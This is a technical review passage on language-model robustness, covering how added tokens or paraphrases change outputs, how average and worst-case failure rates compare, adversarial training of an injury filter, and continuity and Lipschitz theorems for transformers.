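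The experiments used Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b on Wikipedia extracts of 8 to 32 tokens. Adding up to ten tokens could make the true next token the model's most likely prediction more than 97% of the time. The same was possible at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model had originally considered most likely. For target tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46.4%. But some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer additions.

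These percentages are lower bounds, and they don't measure how often the model makes errors. Text placed before an extract can legitimately change which word should come next, and when the added text makes the true next token the most likely one, the model's prediction has improved. High reachability shows that a few tokens can change the output to almost anything, but not that the output should have stayed the same.

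Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how much added tokens can change the output of one attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average at each position. Let g be the total weight of the original tokens before normalization, and c the total weight of the added ones. Adding the tokens multiplies the original tokens' contribution by g/(g + c). The added tokens' contribution has a length of at most cB/(g + c), where B is the greatest possible length of an added token's value vector.

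Suppose that the original output has a component of length s at right angles to the desired output. To reach the desired output, the added tokens must cancel what remains of this component, which is possible only if

g·s / (g + c) ≤ c·B / (g + c), or s ≤ (c/g) · B

If each added token can have a weight of at most w, then c is at most kw. The added tokens therefore cannot produce the desired output when s > k·w·B/g.

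The limit is proportional to the number of added tokens and also depends on how much attention they can receive. Suppose 100 original tokens have a weight of 1 each, there are five added tokens, and B = 2. If the added tokens also have weights of at most 1, they can cancel a component no longer than 5 × 1 × 2/100 = 0.1. If their weights can reach 50, the limit is 5. The weights are exponentials of inner products, so they can be large enough to give a small part of the text a large share of the influence. The theorem covers a single layer, so it doesn't limit an added string's effect on a whole transformer.

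### Is an added string a small change?

Added strings make up very different shares of the combined text, and the table gives approximate figures. The lengths used for the GSM8K problems and the entailment hypotheses are averages reported by Zhu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues.

| Experiment | Original text | Added | Share of combined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, longest documents | thousands of tokens | 10 to 27 tokens | about 0.5% |
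| Chen and colleagues, GSM8K | about 59 tokens | 5 tokens | 8% |
| Wallace and colleagues, entailment | about 8 words | 1 word | 11% |
| Bhargava and colleagues | 8 to 32 tokens | up to 10 tokens | 24% to 56% |

A string that makes up half of the text is not a small change. A suffix on a long document is a small proportion of the text, but adding it still takes several edits because edit distance counts every inserted token. On one long email, a seven-token suffix lowered Jev's probability for the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.23, a change of 0.76. By the same argument as for several typos, at least one of the seven insertions must change the probability by at least 0.76/7, or about 0.11. That is a substantial change for one token, but far less than the change of at least 0.69 from one letter in *HotFlip*.

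A matched control also puts the random tokens in the same position as the optimized ones, partly because position affects which input vectors change. In a model that adds a vector for each token's position, as in Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, adding five tokens at the start shifts every later token five places and so changes its input vector, while adding five tokens at the end leaves the earlier input vectors unchanged.

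The length and position of added text don't determine whether the correct answer changes. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the answer, while adding a whole paragraph about the weather before an arithmetic problem leaves it the same. Even when the correct answer stays the same, a large change in output is weaker evidence of discontinuity after many insertions than after one. Neighbourhoods that include added text must also set a maximum length, as certificates for suffixes do, because otherwise they would contain infinitely many texts.

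## The average and the worst measured on the same system

A language model can answer 99.9% of the variants of its test questions correctly and still get at least one variant of most questions wrong. This happens when the failures are spread across most of the questions instead of concentrated in a few, and the average can be the same in both cases. A few experiments have measured both the average and the worst result on the same system, so we can check how well one predicts the other.

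### From one failure rate to the worst of many

Suppose that every text has n neighbours, and that the model answers each neighbour wrongly with probability q. Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one neighbour makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The model then answers all n neighbours correctly with probability (1 − q)^n, and the probability of at least one failure is

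1 − (1 − q)^n

For q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. For the 9,400 single-character substitutions in a 100-character text, it is above 99.9%.

Real failures aren't independent, because the neighbours of a text are versions of the same question in nearly the same words. The model is likely to fail on many neighbours of a hard question, and perhaps on none of an easy one. In every row of the table, a hypothetical model fails on 1,000 of a million neighbours (1,000 for each of 1,000 texts), so its average failure rate is 0.1%.

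| How the 1,000 failures are spread | Texts with at least one failing neighbour |
|---|---|
| One failure per text | 100% |
| Independently | 63% |
| 100 failures on each of ten texts | 1% |
| All on one text | 0.1% |

The share of texts with at least one failing neighbour can be anywhere from q to nq (or 100%, if nq is larger). A low average limits how many texts can fail on a large share of their neighbours. With q = 0.001, at most 0.2% of texts can fail on half or more. But if n is at least 1,000, every text could still have one failing neighbour, which is enough for a search to succeed.

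Results for several variants of each question show how much failures cluster. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions so that the meaning stays the same but other models answer incorrectly. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, and counted a failure only if a language model judged that the paraphrase had kept the meaning. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with the smaller of their two paraphrasing models. The last column applies the formula to the first, with n = 5.

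| Model | Error on one paraphrase | Error on at least one of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 62.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.8% | 48.3% | 89.9% |

GPT-5's failures were strongly clustered. Its two figures are consistent with about 14% of the questions failing on just over half of their paraphrases and the rest never failing, although other patterns would fit too. Qwen2.5-3B's failures were close to independent.

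Clustering can also reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3.1-8B made fewer errors than DeepSeek-V3 on a single paraphrase but more on the worst of five paraphrases. The comparison is rough because each model was tested on a different set of questions. The paraphrases also came from a model trained to expose errors, so even the error rates in the first column are higher than ordinary rewording would produce.

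### Eleven wordings of the same request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured average and worst performance on requests like those users send to a chatbot. They took 100 requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and checked and revised the paraphrases by hand. In one example, a request for a daily exercise routine from Monday to Sunday becomes a request for a seven-day workout plan.

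Seven models answered all eleven wordings of each request. GPT-4 Turbo estimated the probability that each answer was better than one of its own, so a score of 50 means equal quality. For the worst score, Cao and colleagues took the lowest of the eleven scores for each request and averaged these over all requests. They calculated the best score the same way, using the highest of the eleven.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best |
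|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6 | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.5 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |

The two models with the highest averages also had the highest worst scores. Among the other five, the average ranged from 15.3 to 24.0, but the worst score stayed between 4.2 and 5.4 and didn't rise consistently with the average.

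These failures also clustered on particular requests. If every comparison were a plain win or loss, and Llama-2-70B won each one independently with a probability of 29%, at least one of the eleven wordings would win on 98% of requests, and all eleven would win on almost none. The measured best score, 54.9, is far below the first figure, and the worst score, 9.4, is above the second.

In the most extreme example shown, Llama-2-7B had to decide from an email's subject line whether the email was spam. With the original wording, it answered yes and scored 0.99 out of 1. With a paraphrase that contained an instruction to examine the "email topic" instead, it answered no and scored 0.0005.

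Cao and colleagues considered ten paraphrases enough because the worst score levels off as more are added. For Llama-2-70B, however, the proportional decline in the worst score hardly slows.

| Number of wordings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 9.4 |

Each doubling from one to eight wordings lowers the score by 27% or 28%. If that pattern continued, the worst of 32 wordings would score about 6, so the "worst" in this experiment is only the worst of a small sample.

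The wording may not have caused the whole gap between average and worst, though. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that agents built on language models can give different results when they repeat the same task, and GPT-4 Turbo's judgements may add further variation. Cao and colleagues report no error bars. As in the experiment by Rajeev and colleagues, a fair control would need the same number of attempts, which here means running the original wording eleven times.

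### Predicting and avoiding the worst wording

Cao and colleagues found that the three Llama models had the same worst wording on only 2% of requests and the two Gemma models on 13%, compared with about 0.8% and 9% expected by chance. Users therefore probably can't avoid the worst results by learning which wordings are bad for every model.

They also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They describe the agreement within the Llama and Gemma families (W = 0.44 and 0.55) as moderate. But W depends on the number of models compared. For m models, the average rank correlation between pairs is

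r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives 0.16 for the Llama models, 0.10 for the Gemma models and 0.11 for all seven, so even models from the same family hardly agreed on which wordings were better.

Information from inside the model didn't help much either. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, correlated with better scores on some requests and with worse scores on about as many others. A small network trained to pick the better of two wordings from the model's internal vectors performed near chance. When Cao and colleagues asked four models to choose between the best and worst wordings themselves, Llama-2-70B was correct 59% of the time and the other three were correct 50% to 51% of the time.

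*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) found that Llama-2-13B's score tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase's internal vector was further from the original request's, though the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.36). This helps indicate which requests have a large drop, but it doesn't test whether distance can identify the worst of ten paraphrases. The paper also found that the worst paraphrase was further from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. That may be because the original is an outlier, so a better control would be the distance from the original to an average paraphrase.

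Cao and colleagues tried two remedies that don't require knowing the worst wording. In the first, the model rewrote each request before answering it. In the second, called voting, the model averaged its next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings and wrote a single answer. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | No remedy | Rewriting | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.5 | 9.5 | 22.4 |
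| Llama-2-13B | 24.0 | 10.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.2 | 15.7 | 31.4 |

Rewriting lowered both the average and the worst scores of all three models. Voting raised the worst score of Llama-2-70B from 9.4 to 31.4, but this comparison is misleading because voting gives one answer for all eleven wordings, so the worst, average and best scores must be equal. A real system would have to generate its own paraphrases of whatever the user wrote, and the result could still depend on the user's wording. The change in the average is more informative. Voting raised the average by 2 to 3 points for two models and lowered it by 7 for the third.

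### Steady averages with changing answers

Newer experiments confirm that many answers can change while the average stays steady. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They used deterministic decoding, which removes the random choice of tokens. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results.

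Some of these conflicts didn't involve correct answers. Faghih and colleagues graded each response on the factual benchmarks as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, one of these benchmarks, GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions, although it was correct on only 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. At most 15.9% of questions, the sum of those two figures, could have changed between correct and not correct. On the other changed questions, the model must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

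Occasional flawed paraphrases can also create conflicts. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample of about 1,250 paraphrases asked exactly the same thing as the original. If 5% of paraphrases were flawed, the flaws were independent, and each question had ten paraphrases, the worst-of-n formula implies that about 40% of questions would have at least one flawed paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. Still, measuring the worst of n requires much cleaner test material than measuring an average.

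Majority voting did better here than in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, probably because these questions have short, definite answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original problems and averaged 89.7% over all wordings, but the majority vote was correct on 93.6%. If the model had failed each problem on either every wording or none, the vote would have scored the same as the average. Many of the failures must therefore have been on problems that the model usually solved.

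In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 versions was half a percentage point.

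This is good evidence that scoring had exaggerated the changes in average accuracy, but their data also show many changes on individual questions. For each benchmark, human annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's correctness changed on seven of the 50. On GPQA, a harder science test, correctness changed on nearly half. Over all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 versions. Hua and colleagues regard this as high agreement, but it may be too low for someone who relies on the answer to a particular question.

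In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored information about a user, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 18 of 50 test cases (36%) in the original wording and 17 (34%) after paraphrasing. The paper concludes that the failures don't depend on surface wording, but the totals would be the same whether paraphrasing had changed the result of one case or of 35.

### A filter that rarely fails

In all these experiments, the models failed often enough for testers to measure their average failure rate easily. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied a system that failed much less often. A language model added one sentence to each short story excerpt, and a classifier had to block the sentence if it introduced an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The task stood in for situations in which a single failure could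 be catastrophic.

Ziegler and colleagues set the classifier to block any sentence with an injury score of even 0.2%, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. People who compared the filtered and unfiltered stories found almost no difference in quality.

They then used adversarial training, which means finding texts that the classifier gets wrong and adding them to its training data. They replaced about 11% of the set this way, removing as many ordinary texts as they added to keep the total at 166,210. The table compares the classifier before and after, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The search time is how long contractors spent editing texts before the classifier accepted one that still described an injury. Some used a software tool that helped them choose edits.

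| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Failures per 100,000 accepted sentences | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Before adversarial training, the filtered system produced about one failure in 33,000 accepted sentences. Someone who checked one random sentence every ten seconds would need about 90 hours, on average, to find a failure. A contractor who deliberately edited texts to find one needed 13 to 20 minutes. Both figures can be right because the failure rate covers only sentences that the story generator happened to write, while the search time covers any text a person could reach by editing.

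Adversarial training roughly doubled the search time without a detectable change in the average failure rate. The average might still have improved, because two misses are too few to reveal even a large change. Testers would need roughly 58,000 texts with injuries for each classifier, about 24 times as many as this test contained, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved miss rate at the usual 5% significance level. Ziegler and colleagues also note that random sampling is a very inefficient way to compare highly reliable classifiers.

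Search time is a limited measure of the worst case. If failures take twice as long to find, that doesn't mean half of them are gone, and the result depends on who is searching. The contractors tended to find borderline injuries in the later classifiers, while the researchers, who searched differently, found more blatant ones. The failures found in the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions almost as often, which suggests old weaknesses that training had not removed.

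### When one measure improves

In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, moving from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B raised the average score by 9.7 points but the worst score by only 4.0, and the gap between the worst and best scores grew from 38 to 45 points. Part of the wider gap is probably an effect of the scoring scale, as with the larger models' losses on the reworded MMLU questions. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), based on 132,000 prompt variations, reports a scaling law that links a prompt's average performance to its stability. Any such relationship should be checked for the same effect.

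Training on many wordings can also raise the average without making individual answers more stable. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained four models with several wordings of each instruction. Simply mixing the wordings gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but results for individual examples varied between wordings about as much as they did with other training methods.

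Another method kept mainly the parts of each training update that most versions agreed on. It roughly halved the variation on the two small models, though it lowered accuracy somewhat for one of them. It lost its advantage on the two larger models, which Sadrieh had trained in a less resource-intensive way. It also did little to improve the version with the lowest average accuracy. Lower variation isn't always an improvement, since a model can become consistent by giving the same wrong answer to every version.

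Sadrieh explains why the method had such different effects on single examples and on whole versions by comparing two gaps. The global gap is the difference in average accuracy between the best and worst versions of an instruction. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst results on a single example, averaged over examples. The share of the local gap that a fixed ranking of versions cannot explain is

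1 − global gap / local gap

This share averaged 54%, so more than half of the sensitivity came from versions that suited some examples and not others. Replacing one instruction with a better one could not have removed that part.

Fu and Barez trained models to withstand bad wordings and tested them on the requests collected by Cao and colleagues. During training, they added disturbances to a model's internal vectors as a substitute for paraphrases. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the worst score from 1.4 to 2.0 and barely changed the average, which went from 15.4 to 15.5. Another method, which trained the model to answer paraphrases alike, reached a worst score of 3.1 but lowered the average to 11.6. Neither method came close to closing the gap between the best and worst scores, since the best score remained above 37 with both.

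In the two main cases, neither measure reliably predicted the other. The average separated the two strongest models that Cao and colleagues tested from the other five, but it was a poor predictor of the worst scores among those five. Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers that looked equally good on average, each missing two or three injuries in ordinary text, but contractors needed twice as long to find a failure in the last classifier as in the first.

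The spread of failure probabilities across inputs is more informative than their average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an undesired output and uses the largest of these probabilities to forecast how the risk grows as a system handles more queries. The forecast assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, so it covers rare failures in ordinary use but not failures from edits that a determined search could find.

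## Theorems on whether transformers are continuous

Experiments cover only the texts and edits that someone tries, but a few theorems about the transformer architecture apply to all texts. Some of them imply that a small enough change to a long text barely affects the output. This seems to contradict the searches in which a single typo or word reversed the model's answer. Whether they conflict depends on how small the change must be, which the theorems don't quantify.

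### How much one token can matter in a long text

Hahn (2019) proved the earliest of these results in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Changing one token other than the last in a text of n tokens changes the vector that the transformer computes at the last position by at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the model's parameters.

The limit exists because attention computes a weighted average. If every attention score lies between −b and b, the weights before normalization lie between e^(−b) and e^b, so one token's share of the attention is at most

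e^(2b) / (e^(2b) + n − 1)

With b = 1 and n = 1,000, this limit is 0.7%. With b = 5, it is 96%, and it falls below 1% only when the text exceeds about 2.2 million tokens. For any b, the limit eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it may not restrict anything at the text lengths people use.

Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running state, have no such limit. Hahn's example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent network can store the parity so far and flip it each time it reads a one, so changing a single symbol reverses its final state however long the string is.

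Hahn's result doesn't stop a transformer from getting parity right. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the parameters of a small transformer by hand so that it solves parity at every length. Its first layer averages the symbols, which gives the share of ones, and its second layer tests whether their number is odd or even. If the input has an even length n, counting a marker at the start, the score for "odd" is

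s = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c is a positive constant and the sign is plus when the number of ones is odd. Since tanh(c) is below 1, the probability of "odd" for n = 100 is at most 0.50005 when "odd" is correct and at least 0.49995 when it isn't. Flipping one symbol therefore always reverses the chosen answer but moves the probabilities by no more than 0.0001. At n = 1,000, the score is at most 0.000002, less than the typical margin at which a change of number format altered TinyLlama's output in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

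Chiang and Cholak also found two ways around the limit. One uses layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. If it divides by the vector's exact standard deviation, it turns the pair (s, −s) into the same large values however small s is, so the model can be as confident as its designer likes. This works because the rescaling is not continuous at zero. Practical implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the rescaling continuous, and confidence again declines as the input gets longer.

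The other way is to multiply the attention scores by log n. A score of c becomes c · log n, and its weight becomes n^c. If one token has a score of 1 and all others have a score of 0, that token keeps about half of the attention at any length. Chiang and Cholak introduced this change because transformers trained on a simpler task, reporting the first symbol of a string, often failed on strings longer than those in training. The change fixed the problem. Their trained transformers never learned parity, although the version with hand-set parameters shows that a solution exists.

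### A continuity theorem for decoder-only models

Hahn's argument works for encoders, in which every position attends to the whole text. Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Changing the first token can then greatly alter the next few positions, because they average over only a few tokens. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that this effect remains limited.

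Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers with bounded positional encoding, meaning that the numbers marking each token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text is. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, independent of text length, such that if two texts of n tokens have the same last token and differ in at most δn positions, each possible next token's probability differs between them by at most ε. So if the most probable next token for one text leads every other token by more than 2ε, it is also the most probable for the other text.

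Pasten and colleagues measure the distance between texts as the share of positions that differ, because continuity would be trivial if distance were the number of edits. Changing one token in a text of n tokens then moves it by 1/n, which approaches zero as texts get longer. Requiring a single δ to work for all lengths therefore rules out some functions, such as a program that outputs parity with full confidence, since flipping one symbol reverses its output at any length.

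The proof goes through the model layer by layer. Two sequences of vectors count as similar if all but a small share of their positions hold nearly equal vectors. The vectors and positional encodings stay within fixed limits, so each attention weight before normalization lies between two positive constants, c and C. A share δ of the positions can therefore receive at most a share δC/c of the attention. The remaining positions hold nearly equal vectors in both sequences, so their weights and values are also nearly equal. If the last vectors of the two input sequences are close, the last vectors of the two output sequences are close too.

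That isn't enough for the next layer, which uses all the positions. In a text of 10,000 tokens with ten changed tokens, all at the beginning, the outputs at the first positions may be completely different. But by position 500, the changed tokens make up at most 2% of what the position can attend to, and the percentage keeps falling. The proof therefore excludes the first 500 positions and the changed tokens, which together are at most about 5% of the text, and shows that the outputs at the remaining positions stay close to the originals. The output sequences are similar again, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

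The theorem of Pasten and colleagues is very general because the parts of the model must be continuous but don't have to be Lipschitz. It covers the common sinusoidal and rotary positional encodings, and layer normalization with the usual small constant. It doesn't cover attention scores multiplied by log n. The drawback of this generality is that the proof gives no value for δ. To guarantee that a layer's outputs are within a given distance of each other, its inputs must be even closer together, and the ratio C/c can be enormous because the weights are exponentials. A δ worked out from the proof for a deep model would probably be tiny.

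### Why one edit can still change the answer

Suppose that for some model and some ε, the largest δ that works is 0.001. The theorem then allows one changed token in a text of 1,000 tokens and ten in a text of 10,000. It allows none in a text of 999 tokens, so it does not apply to a typo in a 60-token arithmetic problem. Earlier experiments mostly searched short texts, and many of their edits are of a form the theorem excludes.

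| Experiment | Edit | Approximate share of the text | Does the theorem cover this kind of edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | replaced tokens | 5% or 30% | yes, if the last token stays the same |
| Gan and colleagues | one typo in a math problem | 2% | only if the number of tokens stays the same |
| Chen and colleagues | five tokens in front of a math problem | 8% | no |
| Liu and colleagues | suffix on a long document | 0.5% | no |

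The theorem does not cover insertions because it compares texts position by position. Inserting one token at the start shifts all the others by one place, so the two versions may differ at almost every position. Typos often have the same effect by splitting a word into more tokens.

The condition on the last token is easier to meet. Chat systems usually add a marker after the user's text to open the model's turn, so the last token is the same whatever the user writes. Still, when Pasten and colleagues changed symbols in a string of zeros, changes near the end affected the next token most, and early changes had almost no effect.

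The theorem covers any fixed number of written reasoning steps, because a transformer with more layers could carry them out. But reasoning models often write more steps for longer problems, and no fixed number of extra layers can replace those, so models that do this are another exception. Whether some version of the theorem holds for them is an open question.

Experiments can put an upper bound on δ. If changing one token in a 400-token text moves some probability by more than ε, then δ for that ε must be less than 1/400. Unchanged answers cannot establish a lower bound, however many there are, because the theorem covers every pair of texts at every length.

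### When the output should have changed

Pasten and colleagues tested their prediction on several language models with a string of 190 zeros. They asked each model to continue the string, then changed randomly chosen zeros to ones, but never the last symbol. When they changed one symbol, no model predicted a different next symbol in any of 100 trials. When they changed nine, almost all the models still predicted the same next symbol every time.

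This is a weak test of the worst case, because 100 random draws with repetition would typically cover only about 41% of the 189 possible single changes. Testing all 189 would have given the exact result for this neighbourhood. The experiment also recorded only the chosen symbol, so it doesn't show how far the probabilities moved.

Predicting another zero is sensible in that experiment, but the same stability can be an error in other tasks. In a second test, Pasten and colleagues made two versions of each of 100 Python functions, differing in a single token. One version was valid, and the other had a syntax error, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. They asked each model whether the code would compile. A model must give opposite answers to the two versions to get both right.

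Llama-3-8B gave the two versions different answers in 21% of the pairs. Phi-4, a model trained largely on code, always gave both versions the same answer. That answer is correct for exactly one version in each pair, so phi-4 scored 50%, the same as random guessing. Llama-3-8B scored at most 60.5%, because it could have been right about both versions in 21% of the pairs and was right about only one in the other 79%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, did much better but still failed on at least 20% of the pairs.

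Pasten and colleagues see these failures as signs of continuity at practical scales. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because a model may also fail because it is bad at finding syntax errors or tends to give one answer. If continuity is the cause, failures should become more common as the code around the same error gets longer. When the researchers tried shorter functions, models trained to follow instructions still made errors in more than 15% of cases. But the shorter functions were also simpler, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

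The theorem does make some failures unavoidable. Pasten and colleagues say that a model eventually learns an infinite sequence if, from some length onwards, it always gives the true next symbol a higher probability than any other, by at least a fixed margin. Suppose one sequence is all zeros, and another has a one at every square position (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and zeros elsewhere. The two differ at 100 of the first 10,000 positions, or 1%, and at 1,000 of the first million, or 0.1%. However small δ is, the share of positions that differ eventually falls below it. From then on, a model that has eventually learned the all-zeros sequence must wrongly predict a zero at every square position in the other sequence. No transformer covered by the theorem can therefore eventually learn both.

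The model's average accuracy on the squares would look excellent, because zero is the right prediction at 99.9% of the first million positions. Its errors would fall on exactly the symbols that distinguish the sequence from a string of zeros.

The same argument rules out learning all periodic sequences at once, since a sequence with a one after every 10,000 symbols is also very close to a sequence with no ones. In tests with ten repetitions of a pattern, most models continued it correctly for periods up to about ten symbols, but each of these models failed beyond some critical period. Two Gemma models showed no such limit within the range tested.

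A robustness test that counts only changed answers would give phi-4 a perfect score on the Python functions. The easiest way to make a model insensitive is to make it ignore its input, since a program that always gives the same answer has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Low sensitivity is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the model also passes a test in which a small edit changes the correct answer.

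### How steep attention can be

A Lipschitz constant would limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input, which the theorem does not do. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible input vectors.

An example with three tokens shows why. Suppose that each vector is a single number, the score of two tokens is their product, and the tokens are 0, s and −s. The first token has a score of zero with every token, so it gives each one a weight of 1/3, and its output is 0. If it moves slightly above 0, its score with s rises and its score with −s falls, and the output moves towards s. The rate at which the output changes with the first token is

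(1 + 2s²) / 3

This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be as large as we like, no single constant works for every s.

For real text, s can't be arbitrarily large. A vocabulary contains a finite number of tokens, so their embeddings have a maximum length, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. Normalization also limits the vectors that enter later layers. These limits make the constant finite, but its value depends on them. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that scores tokens by distance instead of inner product. Its constant is finite for each text length, even if the inputs are unbounded.

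Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated how large the constant can be for standard attention. For the kind used in decoder-only models, they proved that

K ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n )

Here n is the number of tokens, R is the maximum length of an input vector, and ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are the largest factors by which the layer's score and value matrices can stretch a vector. If R stays fixed, quadrupling the number of tokens roughly doubles the bound.

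Growth with √n is compatible with Hahn's limit, which shrinks as 1/n, because Hahn considered the output at one position, while Castin and colleagues combined the changes at all n positions. Suppose every position gives all its attention to one token, and this token's value moves by 1. Then all n outputs move by 1, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is √n.

In that case one token holds all the attention, which Hahn's limit rules out when the text is long enough. Castin and colleagues calculated how long the text must be. The worst case keeps growing roughly as √n up to a length of about e^(2R²γ), where γ depends on the score matrix. For BERT and GPT-2 with real text, R²γ is on the order of 100 to 1,000, and even the lower figure gives a length of e^200, a number with 87 digits. Bounds that use only the size of the vectors therefore can't rule out that one token dominates a layer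 at any practical length. Limits based on 1/n would need to use more information about the vectors that real text produces.

Steepness usually grows more slowly on real text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured the steepness of attention layers on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random parameters, it grew roughly as n^(1/4), a factor of 2.7 over this range, compared with 7.1 for √n. To get √n growth, they had to construct inputs that correspond to no text, with one vector pointing in a chosen direction and all the others identical. In the trained GPT-2, however, steepness sometimes grew faster than √n. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the vectors tended to change in size with the length of the text, so R didn't stay fixed.

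These measurements describe tiny movements of the vectors, so a low steepness doesn't guarantee that replacing a whole token will have a small effect.

### Training with an enforced limit

A bound on a whole model's Lipschitz constant has to combine the constants of its layers. If one function has constant K₁ and another has K₂, applying one after the other gives a constant of at most K₁ · K₂, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Twelve layers, each with a constant of 10, give a bound of 10^12.

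Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep this product small. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also removed layer normalization, scaled down the attention scores and changed how each layer adds its result to its input. In an ordinary transformer, a block (an attention or feedforward part) adds its output to its input. If both have constant 1, the bound doubles at every step. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead, so a block with constant K changes the bound L to

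(1 − α) L + α K L

where α is one divided by the number of layers. If K = 1, the bound stays the same at any depth. If K = 100 and there are 12 blocks with α = 1/12, each block multiplies the bound by 9.25, and the final bound is about 4 × 10^11.

The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens predicted correctly, and an activation is an intermediate number the model computes.

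| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the bound to 10^264 and train on four times as much text. A tight bound did much less harm on a small task. A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text better than a published baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

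Even a bound of 10 gives only a loose guarantee for text. The method limits the size of each embedding to 1, so replacing a token can move an input vector by up to 2, and the bound allows the output scores to move by up to 20.

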